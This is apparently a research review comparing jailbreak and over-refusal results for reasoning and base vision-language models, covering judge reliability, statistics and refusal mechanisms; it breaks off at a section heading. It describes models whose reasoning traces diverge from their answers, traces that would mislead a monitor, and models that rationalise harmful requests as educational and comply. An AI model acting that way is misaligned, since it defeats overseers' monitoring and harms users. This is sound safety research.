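Researchers judge responses by searching for refusal phrases, running a trained classifier, prompting a language model or asking people. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on testing models with harmful requests. Only five gave their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition.

They then applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two text models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 responses by hand and found attack success rates of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3, not a significant difference. One classifier missed misinformation and gave rates of 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama-3 look safer. Another flagged refusals that mentioned weapons and gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama-3 look less safe. The rate also depended on the threshold. When a judge rated harm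 from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successful attacks gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

Judges that react to alarming words may be a particular problem in tests of how reasoning affects refusals. A model that has reasoned about a danger may name it when it refuses, and the judge could then count the refusal as harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how unequal errors can create a difference between two equally safe systems. If α is the true share of harmful responses, the expected attack success rate is:

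E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. In their example, α is 50% for both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first system but 90% and 30% for the second. If researchers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

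α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. To use it in a test of reasoning, researchers have to check a sample of responses by hand in each condition, because error rates measured without reasoning may not apply when the model reasons. Shi and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-4o, with a majority of human annotators and found 92.2% agreement on whether a response was harmful. This single figure does not show whether the errors were equally common with and without reasoning.

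*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automated judges. The study collected 6,642 human labels for text responses to harmful requests, most of them disguised using jailbreaks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

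These responses were unusually hard to judge. The researchers asked people to rate only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated 78% of them harmless. That selection left out most plain refusals, which are easy to recognise. In Wan and colleagues' test, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. Judges may therefore be reliable on clear refusals but not on the borderline responses that decide a close comparison.

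### Measuring over-refusal and ordinary ability

*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tests for over-refusal with a simple instruction to describe an image. The images contain written instructions, which are harmful in 1,200 images and harmless in another 1,200. Each image also comes in five altered versions, such as a rotated one, for a total of 14,400 images.

Describing an image is a legitimate task, so Ren and colleagues count a flat refusal as over-refusal. Their ideal response is a safe completion, which describes the harmless parts and warns about the danger without giving harmful details. The best of 18 models produced safe completions for only 12.9% of the harmful images.

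The refusal rate alone is hard to interpret on this test. Ren and colleagues list a human baseline of 100% for both refusal and safe completion, so the ideal response counts as both. The harmless images are also too easy to reveal much over-refusal, since 17 of the 18 models refused fewer than 2% of them. Harmless requests that look dangerous, like those in the safe half of MSSBench, are a useful addition.

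*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong et al., 2026) scores safety and helpfulness separately in conversations about everyday tasks. It does not count a vague warning or an uninformative refusal as safe, so a model cannot score well by being cautious about everything.

The comparison should include accuracy on ordinary tasks because training can make a model worse overall, as R1-Onevision's later benchmark scores suggest. Perception tests are especially useful because they help show whether a model failed to refuse because it misread the image or because its tendency to refuse had weakened.

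### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 73 of 202 requests with reasoning and to 48 without it. The rates are 36.1% and 23.8%, a difference of 12.4 percentage points. The difference would vary with another sample of similar requests, and its standard error estimates by how much:

SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ] = √[ 0.361 · 0.639/202 + 0.238 · 0.762/202 ] ≈ 0.045

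The 95% confidence interval for the increase in harmful answers is 12.4 ± 1.96 · 4.5, or roughly 3.5 to 21 points. This is good evidence of an increase, but the true increase could be small or very large.

The formula assumes that the two conditions used different requests. When they share the same requests, researchers can instead look at how the result changed for each one. Let b be the number of requests that led to harm only with reasoning, and c the number that led to harm only without it. The difference is still (b − c)/n, but its standard error is:

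SE_paired = √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

| Harmful in both conditions | Only with reasoning (b) | Only without reasoning (c) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 56 | 31 | 3.5 to 21.3 points |
| 40 | 33 | 8 | 6.4 to 18.4 points |

Both rows give the same totals of 73 and 48. The first shows roughly what would happen if results in the two conditions were unrelated, and its interval matches the unpaired one. In the second, which is more likely in practice, many requests cause trouble in both conditions. The paired analysis removes that shared difficulty, so the interval is narrower. McNemar's test, which Wan and colleagues used to compare two jailbreak methods on the same requests, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. Readers cannot run this test from two percentages, so researchers need to publish the result for each request.

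The intervals are too narrow if the requests are not independent. MM-SafetyBench pairs each of its 1,680 questions with three images, for 5,040 pairs in total, and a model that refuses a question with one image is more likely to refuse it with another. Treating each question as one unit avoids counting nearly the same evidence three times.

Results also vary between runs. Deng and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times on the same 195 conversations, and the standard deviation of the safety rate was as high as 3.6 points. Small categories add to the uncertainty: FigStep has only 50 examples per category, according to *SafeBench* (2024). If 15 of the 50 lead to harmful answers, the rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 44%.

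### Comparing rates between papers

Even large differences between papers can come from how researchers ran their tests. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the researchers had allowed the new method 392 responses per request and the older one a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 to each of 160 unmodified requests, using a setting that makes outputs more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was labelled harmful.

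The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. In Nguyen, Menon and colleagues' tests on three text models, one jailbreak method succeeded 96.0% of the time when judged by a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that assessed the content. Many of the responses they checked restated the request without refusing or answering it. The researchers also sent Llama 2 unmodified requests 100 times each. The phrase search counted at least one success for every request, and the language model for half.

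*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier warnings that small evaluations give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. A larger sample narrows the intervals but does not correct for differences in the judge or the number of attempts. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 40% for a reasoning model and another reports 25% for its base model, the gap is therefore weak evidence that reasoning made the model less safe. A difference measured within one study, with the same requests and judge, is much stronger evidence.

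## What the comparisons found

The largest increases in harmful answers come from small open models that research groups trained in 2024 and 2025 to reason. Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers less in two stronger models, by about four percentage points in Qwen3-VL-235B and one point in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one 2026 experiment, models became safer after using an image tool, even though they had used it on a separate, harmless task.

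### Five reasoning models and their bases

*SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) compared five open reasoning models (R1-Onevision, MM-Eureka and three versions of Mulberry with different bases) with their base models. Each model received harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud and hate speech to financial advice, once as plain text and once as a jailbreak that used an image. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in each response from 0 to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack. Any response with a stock refusal phrase automatically received 0.

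The average attack success rate was 59.52% for the reasoning models and 28.22% for their base models. Fang and colleagues call this loss of safety the reasoning tax. When they scored only the final answers, the gap shrank from 31.30 percentage points to 25.89, so harmful material in the reasoning traces explains only a small part of it.

The paper's abstract gives a different figure, an increase of 37.44% under jailbreaks, and doesn't show how it was calculated. It matches neither the gap of 31.30 points nor the relative increase of about 111%.

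The two averages probably describe plain requests rather than jailbreaks, because the base models' overall average severity score was 1.43 out of 5, close to their scores on plain requests and far below their scores under attack. The table averages the scores for the ten categories of MM-SafetyBench.

| Reasoning model | Plain requests, base → reasoning | Jailbreaks, base → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
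| R1-Onevision | 1.5 → 3.6 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
| MM-Eureka | 1.5 → 3.2 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| Mulberry-Qwen | 1.2 → 3.3 | 3.9 → 4.3 |
| Mulberry-LLaVA | 1.7 → 3.4 | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| Mulberry-Llama | 2.3 → 2.0 | 2.5 → 3.4 |

In the first four rows, the base models usually refused plain written requests, but the reasoning models did not. Jailbreaks already worked well on the base models, so the jailbreaks' success rate had less room to rise. Most of the measured reasoning tax therefore comes from failures to refuse plain written requests, and it provides little evidence about the effect of images.

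Mulberry-Llama is the exception. On plain requests, its severity score fell in six categories, stayed the same in two and rose in two. Under attack, it rose in nine of the ten categories, going from 0.76 to 3.38 for illegal activities. This is evidence against Fang and colleagues' suggestion that the model could serve as a blueprint for safer reasoning models.

Another much-quoted figure, a 25-fold increase in successful attacks, describes one model in one category. Attacks in the illegal activities category succeeded more than 50% of the time against R1-Onevision, compared with less than 3% against Qwen2.5-VL. A starting rate this low can produce a large ratio even when other categories changed much less. Averaged over the models, the increase for illegal activities was 3.79-fold.

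Fang and colleagues prompted the reasoning models to separate their reasoning from their answer, while the base models simply answered. The gap between the two groups therefore combines the effects of the training, the trace and the prompt. Training on reasoning traces to imitate them cannot be the only cause, because MM-Eureka skipped that stage and still lost most of its resistance to plain requests.

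### A wide spread across seven pairs

A month later, *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models, seven of them alongside their base models. It used three jailbreak benchmarks, where lower scores are safer, and two benchmarks of situation-dependent danger, where higher scores are safer. The table gives the change from base model to reasoning model in percentage points.

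| Reasoning model | FigStep (attack success) | MM-SafetyBench (attack success) | JailBreakV (attack success) | SIUO (safety score) | MSSBench (safety score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | +29.00 | +33.81 | +27.86 | −10.18 | −0.59 |
| Mulberry-Llama | +11.60 | +26.25 | +7.50 | +0.59 | +1.83 |
| R1-Onevision | +5.00 | +13.08 | +19.64 | −12.63 | −1.08 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | +6.60 | +13.75 | +11.43 | +10.93 | +0.98 |
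| LlamaV-o1 | +3.60 | +15.48 | +7.86 | −3.20 | −0.67 |
| LMM-R1 | +3.53 | +1.97 | +6.07 | −2.99 | +0.67 |
| MM-Eureka | +0.80 | +0.48 | −3.21 | 0.00 | −0.25 |

The attack success rate rose by an average of 11.53 points across the three jailbreak benchmarks. LLaVA-CoT accounts for more than a third of the combined increase, and without it the average is 8.4 points. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. FigStep has 500 requests, so sampling error alone could produce four of its seven increases. Lou and colleagues used 280 requests from JailBreakV, and MM-Eureka's improvement on them amounts to nine responses.

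LLaVA-CoT, Mulberry-Llama and LlamaV-o1 all start from Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, yet their attack success rates on MM-SafetyBench rose by 33.81, 26.25 and 15.48 points. Because the three share a base model, these differences must come from their training. LLaVA-CoT's developers deliberately filtered refusals out of its data, which may explain why it had the largest increase, but the comparison does not prove this.

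The two models that learned by reinforcement learning alone, LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, changed least. The MM-Eureka result seems to conflict with Fang and colleagues' result. However, Fang and colleagues tested a version of MM-Eureka that started from Qwen2.5-VL, while Lou and colleagues tested one that started from InternVL2.5-8B. The two groups also used different prompts and requests, so the conflict is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

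Kimi-VL-Thinking was easier to jailbreak than its base model but better at noticing danger on SIUO, where the image and question are harmless separately but unsafe together. In one example, the base model answered directly and overlooked a risk, while the reasoning model examined the details and found it. Reasoning can plausibly have both effects, because a jailbreak tests whether a model resists a harmful request and SIUO tests whether it recognises one.

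Lou and colleagues' table offers little support for their more general claim of improvement on this second kind of test. Kimi-VL-Thinking was the only model to improve substantially on SIUO, and the average score fell by 2.5 points. They also list MM-Eureka among the models that improved, although its score stayed the same on SIUO and fell slightly on MSSBench. All seven reasoning models scored between 48.9% and 54.1% on MSSBench, where a model that helps with every request scores 50%. The reasoning models, like their base models, therefore hardly distinguished safe situations from dangerous ones.

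Attack success rates differed more between developers than between most reasoning models and their base models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on had rates of 0.49% on JailBreakV and 32.20% on FigStep, compared with 50.36% and 89.80% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Lou and colleagues did not test matching versions without thinking, so these results do not show how reasoning affected the models' safety.

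Automated judges produced most of the scores, and Lou and colleagues acknowledge that these judges can miss subtle harm. They used human raters for MSSBench because they had found problems in the automated scoring of its safe half.

### When the trace and the answer disagree

Lou and colleagues also labelled the trace and the answer separately for five models on FigStep. Each response falls into one of four groups.

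| Model | Both safe | Safe trace, harmful answer | Harmful trace, safe answer | Both harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 13.6% | 29.4% | 14.2% | 42.8% |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | 8.4% | 30.4% | 4.6% | 48.2% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 8.8% | 30.2% | 6.4% | 54.6% |
| QVQ-Preview | 24.6% | 46.6% | 4.4% | 24.2% |
| Skywork-R1V | 9.4% | 37.6% | 4.8% | 48.2% |

Answers were usually harmful even when the reasoning trace was safe. R1-Onevision produced a safe trace in 43.0% of cases, 13.6% with a safe answer and 29.4% with a harmful one. Its answers were harmful after about two thirds of safe traces and three quarters of harmful ones. The link between trace and answer was somewhat stronger in the other models, whose answers were harmful after 65% to 80% of safe traces and 85% to 91% of harmful ones. Kimi-VL-Thinking's percentages are less certain because its shares for the four combinations of safe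 or harmful trace and answer add up to only 91.6%.

A "safe" label here means only that the trace contained nothing harmful, not that the model reasoned toward refusing. Lou and colleagues describe cases where the model reasoned little and put the harmful material directly in the answer. In others, the model identified the harmful intent but then reinterpreted the request as educational or humorous and complied.

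Fang and colleagues found a much closer link between traces and answers. They gave three reasoning models 1,000 jailbreak requests and counted a rating above 3 as harmful. Of the harmful answers, 93.7% followed a harmful trace, compared with 59% for R1-Onevision in Lou and colleagues' table. The two studies used different requests and different rules for labelling a trace, and either difference could explain the gap.

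Both groups interpret a safe answer after a harmful trace as self-correction. How often it happens is uncertain. Fang and colleagues report 12.4%, 16.23% and 16.9% in different places in their paper, and Lou and colleagues' table has a range of 9% to 25% of harmful traces.

The opposite failure is more worrying for anyone who relies on the trace as a safeguard. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer with a location, given as a point or box in the image. A robot or a program that operates a computer might act on such an answer directly. Their test, published in October 2026, contains 15,401 harmful questions. They asked each question twice, once for a text answer and once for a location.

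One of the five models, VisionReasoner-7B, always writes a reasoning trace before it gives a location. Most of the test questions check for social bias by asking the model to pick out someone in a photograph who fits a stereotype, although nothing in the picture justifies a choice.

| VisionReasoner-7B | Social bias | Direct harm | Physical danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused when asked for text | 86.1% | 41.0% | 20.1% |
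| Trace argued for refusing a location | 64.5% | 12.5% | 3.0% |
| Refused to give a location | 0.6% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

On social bias, the model often argued in its trace that it should refuse, then marked someone anyway. A system prompt telling it to refuse unethical requests raised the refusal rate to 68.1% in the traces but only to 0.7% in the answers. The other two columns show little or no such conflict. In those, the model rarely argued for refusing, so a monitor that read its traces would have missed most of the harmful requests.

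All five models refused less often when they had to give a location, including models that wrote no separate trace, so the trace did not cause the failure on its own. This comparison also does not test reasoning against no reasoning. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that refusals do not carry over because developers teach models to refuse in text but teach them to give locations through ordinary visual tasks. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and it was also one of the models tested, though not the one in the table.

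### Smaller differences in stronger models

MME-Safety, from September 2026, provides more recent pairs of results. The table gives Shi and colleagues' results for final answers to its 3,801 harmful requests, first without thinking and then with it.

| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Relevant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2V 11B | 14.68% → 43.70% | 71.27% → 35.96% | 84.14% → 70.06% |
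| Qwen3-VL-235B | 11.31% → 15.34% | 77.95% → 71.01% | 84.24% → 82.22% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12.80% → 13.96% | 75.76% → 71.89% | 84.58% → 82.14% |

The harm rate rose with thinking in all three pairs, and Shi and colleagues conclude that thinking consistently makes models less safe. However, the increase for Llama is 25 times the increase for Claude. If the requests are independent, the 95% interval for the increase is about 2.5 to 5.6 points for Qwen3-VL and −0.4 to 2.7 points for Claude, so Claude's harm rate may not have changed at all. These intervals are approximate because many requests in the benchmark share the same underlying intent.

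Claude's refusals fell more clearly, by 3.9 points, with little or no increase in harmful answers. Of the three models, only Claude was tested on the same weights with thinking on and off, so its results are the cleanest evidence in MME-Safety of what a reasoning trace does.

The large result for Llama is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues call the thinking version "11B-T", but Meta released no thinking version of this model. "11B-T" is probably another developer's fine-tuned model, possibly LLaVA-CoT. In that case, the 29-point increase would largely repeat what Lou and colleagues had already found. The two Qwen3-VL versions also have separate weights, so the gap between them reflects the combined effect of training and the reasoning trace.

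The share of relevant answers fell in all three pairs, so the models with thinking understood or addressed slightly fewer requests. Better understanding of the requests therefore does not explain these increases in harm.

Here too, the traces and answers differed in how often they were harmful, and which was worse depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were harmful in 8.32% of cases and its answers in 13.96%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 17.15% and 34.42%. Qwen3-VL-235B's traces were harmful more often than its answers, at 19.60% and 15.34%. A reviewer who read only the traces would have underestimated the risk from Claude and Gemini and overestimated it for Qwen3-VL.

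Models can score well on this benchmark with thinking enabled. Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking had the highest overall score of the 17 models, at 86.24, just ahead of the non-thinking Qwen3-VL-235B at 85.11.

Some newer reasoning models do not share the failure on plain written requests. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking refused between 96.8% and 98.5% of openly harmful written questions, whether it received no image, a harmless photograph, a harmful one or a picture of text. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused between 67.8% and 79.2%. These questions state the harm in words, so they do not test whether the models recognise danger in a photograph.

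Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking also refused harmless questions more often when they came with an image. It refused 2.7% of them as plain text, 10.8% with a safe photograph and 10.6% with an image of random noise. Without the same figures for the ordinary version, it is unclear whether thinking contributed to the increase.

A model can have a low attack success rate while rarely refusing, because evasive and confused responses also count as safe. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) used a judge model to classify safe responses to harmful requests that contained several images. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, 0.91% of the safe responses were refusals that explained the danger, while 90.33% were evasions, in which the model understood the request and replied with harmless generalities. LLaVA-1.5, an older model without reasoning training, also rarely refused, but 46.51% of its safe responses came from misunderstanding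 the request, compared with 8.46% for the GLM model.

### Results that point the other way

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *DeepSight*, from a broad survey of models. On tests with images, reasoning models had an average safety rate of 56.33%, compared with 53.83% for other models. The researchers argue that reasoning lets a model check the image against the text and detect harm that an attacker has split between them. They found no overall advantage for reasoning models in text-only tests.

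The explanation is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it. The two groups contain different models from different developers, and the gap is only 2.5 points. Closed models scored 5.5 points higher than open ones in the same tests, so a small difference in which models are in each group could produce that gap.

The stronger contrary evidence comes from a May 2026 experiment in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models the same 202 questions from MM-SafetyBench under two conditions. In one, the model answered the harmful request directly. In the other, it first solved a harmless visual problem, calling a tool such as an object detector and receiving an image back. It then received the harmful request and the image that went with it, and the judge saw only its final answer to that request.

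| Model | Direct answer | After an image-tool exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.2% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 42.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 36.1% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.1% | 23.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 41.6% | 34.7% |
| Pixtral-Large | 54.0% | 39.1% |

The attack success rate fell for every model, by 14.6 points on average. The models used the tool on an unrelated harmless task before receiving the harmful request, and never used it to examine the harmful image. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier exchange can make a model more cautious, but not that thinking with images about a harmful request makes the model more likely to refuse it. A model like DeepEyes would crop the harmful image after reading the request, and no condition in the experiment tested that.

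Tian and colleagues ran two sets of controls to find out which part of the exchange mattered. They replaced the image that the tool returned, and they removed it to leave an earlier turn in text alone. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-235B:

| What came before the harmful request | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.1% |
| Image-tool exchange | 23.8% |
| The same, with a harmless replacement image | 24.8% |
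| The same, with an unsafe-looking replacement image | 26.2% |
| The same, with a white or noise image | 25.7% |
| A harmless earlier turn, text only | 38.1% |
| An earlier turn on a harmful topic, text only | 35.6% |

The content of the returned image made almost no difference, and even random noise preserved most of the reduction. An earlier text-only turn did not reproduce the reduction. Across all seven models, the text-only results stayed within 7.5 points of the direct answers, sometimes above and sometimes below. Tian and colleagues conclude that the effect comes from calling an image tool rather than from what the tool returns, and they trace it to a shift in the model's internal state.

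For this model, the paper reports the same two figures, 38.1% and 35.6%, for the text-only control and for a different condition in which a generated image came before the harmful request. The match could be a coincidence, but a labelling mistake seems at least as likely. The other six models have their own text-only results, so the general conclusion does not depend on this model's control.

The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for Qwen3-VL-235B's reduction in attack success rate runs from about 3.5 to 21 points. Five runs of Qwen3-VL-8B after the tool exchange, with identical settings, gave rates from 17.3% to 24.8%. All were below its direct rate of 34.2%, so run-to-run variation alone is unlikely to explain the drop. But 85 of the 202 questions come from the five scenarios, such as legal and financial advice, in which an ordinary answer can count as harmful. The attack success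 rate also doesn't distinguish refusals from answers that were safer because the change of task confused the model.

A small test with EMU-3, a different model that can generate images itself, suggests that not every image in the context makes a model safer. The attack success rate was 72.4% when EMU-3 answered directly, 79.2% when a neutral generated image came first, and 83.9% when a harmful one did. With 202 questions, only the increase with harmful images is clearly larger than sampling error. EMU-3 could not use the image tool, so Tian and colleagues could not test whether a tool exchange would make it safer.

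### The leading models of late 2026

None of these comparisons covers the strongest models of late 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only closed model here with results for thinking both on and off, dates from February 2025. Shayegani and colleagues tested newer closed models, but only with reasoning off, so their results can't show how reasoning affects refusals. On their questions about physical danger, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of requests for a text answer and 39.6% of requests for a location. Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 27.4% and 3.7%, respectively.

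Users may be unable to turn off thinking in some models. According to claudekit, a third-party guide, thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and users can change only the level of effort and see at most a summary of the trace. If this is right, outside researchers could test the effect of trace length by comparing low effort with high effort, but they could not test the model without a trace or score the full trace for harm.

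Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled prompts related to Anthropic's usage policy about as well as earlier models, with very low over-refusal. Their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse in some cases. This summary combines different kinds of input and does not isolate the effect of thinking, so it is unknown whether the small increase in harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-235B would appear in these models, or whether thinking now helps them refuse harmful images.

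Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its own thinking. A cautious trace from a model with that ability may be weaker evidence that its answer will be cautious.

### The findings side by side

Changes in the table are in percentage points unless otherwise noted. A positive change in harmful responses means the model was less safe with reasoning, or after the exchange described.

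| Study | Comparison | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Five reasoning models and their bases, probably on plain requests | Harmful responses +31.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | Mulberry-Llama and its base | Severity out of 5: 2.3 → 2.0 on plain requests, 2.5 → 3.4 on jailbreaks |
| Lou and colleagues | Seven reasoning models and their bases, three jailbreak benchmarks | Harmful responses +11.5 on average, from −3.2 to +33.8 |
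| Lou and colleagues | The same seven pairs on SIUO | Safety score −2.5 on average, from −12.6 to +10.9 |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama-3.2V 11B and an unidentified thinking version | Harmful answers +29.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B, separate weights | Harmful answers +4.0 |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same weights | Harmful answers +1.2, possibly chance |
| Shayegani and colleagues | VisionReasoner's trace and its answer, social bias | Trace argued for refusal in 64.5% of cases, answer refused in 0.6% |
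| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning and non-reasoning models from different developers | Safety rate +2.5 |
| Tian and colleagues | Seven models, directly and after a harmless image-tool task | Harmful responses −14.6 on average, from −23.2 to −6.9 |
| Tian and colleagues | EMU-3, directly and after a generated image | Harmful responses +6.8 (neutral image) and +11.5 (harmful image) |

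## Finding out why reasoning weakens or strengthens a refusal

An attack success rate shows whether a model became less safe, but not why. R1-Onevision might answer more harmful requests than Qwen2.5-VL because training damaged its refusals, because its reasoning traces lead it away from refusing, or because neither model learned to apply refusals to pictures. If training damaged the refusals, the model should stay unsafe when it answers without a trace. If the traces are the cause, cutting them short should make the model safer, and if the pictures are the cause, replacing them with text should make it safer.

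The best tests change one thing (the training data, the reasoning trace, the input or the model's internal state) and measure how refusals change. Researchers have run most of these tests on text models, so the results may not carry over to images.

### Training that overwrites refusals

Fine-tuning changes weights that refusals may depend on, and nothing in a dataset of mathematics problems trains the model to keep refusing. If training had erased the refusals, a reasoning model would comply with harmful requests whether or not it wrote a trace.

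In March 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*. They tested three text models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on harmful requests, with the trace on and off. The models were far less safe with it on, and Chen and colleagues conclude that safety falls only once the trace is enabled. The refusals were therefore still there after training. But this test compares two settings of each trained model, so it could miss a smaller loss that had already occurred in training. These models are also an odd choice for studying overwriting, because DeepSeek documented no safety training for its distilled models, only for their teacher, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*

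*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of effect in Qwen3 text models, which can run with or without a reasoning trace on the same weights. GPT-4.1 scored each response to a harmful request from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.39% | 22.94% |
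| Qwen3-8B | 9.76% | 15.72% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.63% | 23.12% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.41% | 14.10% |

Overwriting cannot explain these increases, because the weights are the same in both columns.

Training itself can still make harmful answers more common. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight text models on mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. The rate of harmful answers rose by about one point on average after training on plain calculations, and by about five points after training on GSM8K, whose word problems take several steps. When they kept the text of the questions but changed the task to copying out earlier information, training changed the rate by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for the reasoning version. So the increase came from learning to reason, not just from more training on mathematical text. The link with difficulty is less certain, since Qwen3-4B's rate rose more after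 training on plain calculations than on GSM8K.

To see how this happens inside the network, they looked for neurons on which refusals depend. Switching these neurons off raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.26 points, while switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it by 2.19. Accuracy in mathematics fell too, by 18.19 points compared with 7.32 for random neurons. Refusing and calculating therefore share part of the network, and training one could disturb the other. Yan and colleagues measure the overlap during fine-tuning with a score called reciprocal activation shift:

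RAS = 2 · δ_safe · δ_math / (δ_safe + δ_math)

Here δ_safe is how much the neurons' activity shrinks on harmful requests, and δ_math is how much it grows on mathematics problems. The score is high only if both changes are large. Its correlation with the loss of safety was 0.89 across eight checkpoints of Qwen3-4B, but the average over four models was 0.65, and for Phi3.5-Mini it was only 0.30. Checkpoints from a single training run are also weak evidence of cause, because many quantities drift in the same direction during training.

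### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

If training causes part of the damage, the training method might matter. In tests by Lou and colleagues, attack success rates across three jailbreak benchmarks rose by an average of 18 points for three models that learned by imitation (LLaVA-CoT, LlamaV-o1 and Mulberry-Llama). They rose by an average of less than 2 points for LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka, which used reinforcement learning alone.

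However, the three imitators all started from Llama 3.2 Vision, which had the lowest attack success rate of the base models on MM-SafetyBench (38.45%). The bases of LMM-R1 and MM-Eureka started at 66.18% and 59.64%, so they had less safety to lose. R1-Onevision is a fairer comparison for LMM-R1, since both come from the Qwen2.5-VL family and their bases had similar rates. R1-Onevision, which imitated traces before its reinforcement learning, worsened by 12.6 points, and LMM-R1 by 3.9. This still suggests that imitation does more harm, but the two models differ in size and data, and Fang and colleagues found a large loss in a version of MM-Eureka that had skipped imitation.

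Text models do not fit the pattern. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 67.0% for Skywork-OR1-7B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, and between 50.6% and 66.0% for the three DeepSeek models, which learned by imitation. The rate for Qwen3-8B was only 26.4%. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, that model also learned from a larger model's outputs, without reinforcement learning. The content of those outputs may matter more than the training method. Testing this would require training one vision-language model both ways on the same questions, as Meng and colleagues did to compare accuracy, and then measuring refusals.

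### Long traces and the signal for refusal

Even if a model initially detects that a request is harmful, its internal signal for refusal might fade during a long chain of reasoning. If the model writes two thousand tokens about how to solve the request before answering, the request is far back in the context and most of the recent text is the model's own reasoning. Research on one jailbreak has reported this kind of dilution.

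Researchers look for the signal with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state:

P(refusal) = σ(W · h + b)

Here h is the internal state at one token, W and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. If long traces diluted the signal, the probe's output should fall gradually as the trace gets longer.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found a much more sudden change in text models. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose early in the trace, stayed high for most of it, and collapsed at the last few tokens, which are fixed and close the reasoning section. Until then, the score was about as high as in safer models of the same family, which showed little or no collapse. When Yin and colleagues cut the trace short, the collapse was smaller and the models refused more often, so the reasoning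 contributes to the collapse.

Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They passed each head's output through the probe separately to see whether it pushed towards or away from refusal. Switching off the roughly 3% of heads that pushed away from refusal most strongly brought the attack success rate below 10%. This is causal evidence that these heads suppress refusals. It is less clear whether they do anything else, because the ablation tests used harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would pass these tests. They also warn that removing many heads can make a model's output break down.

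Because the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, it may partly detect whether the request is harmful. A high score in the middle of a trace could then mean that the model has detected harm, not that it is likely to refuse.

Yan and colleagues trained one probe to separate harmful from harmless requests and another to separate harmful requests the model refused from those it answered. In Qwen3-4B, the first probe worked with thinking on and off. The second worked with thinking off, especially at the empty space where a trace would have been, but refusals and answers overlapped inside a written trace. Removing attention heads that focus on the empty space weakened the refusal signal more than removing random heads. On this evidence, the model's internal activity reflects the harmfulness of a request throughout the reasoning, but does not yet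 show there whether the model will refuse. This would fit Yin and colleagues' results if their plateau mostly reflects recognition of harm.

### More thinking time as a test

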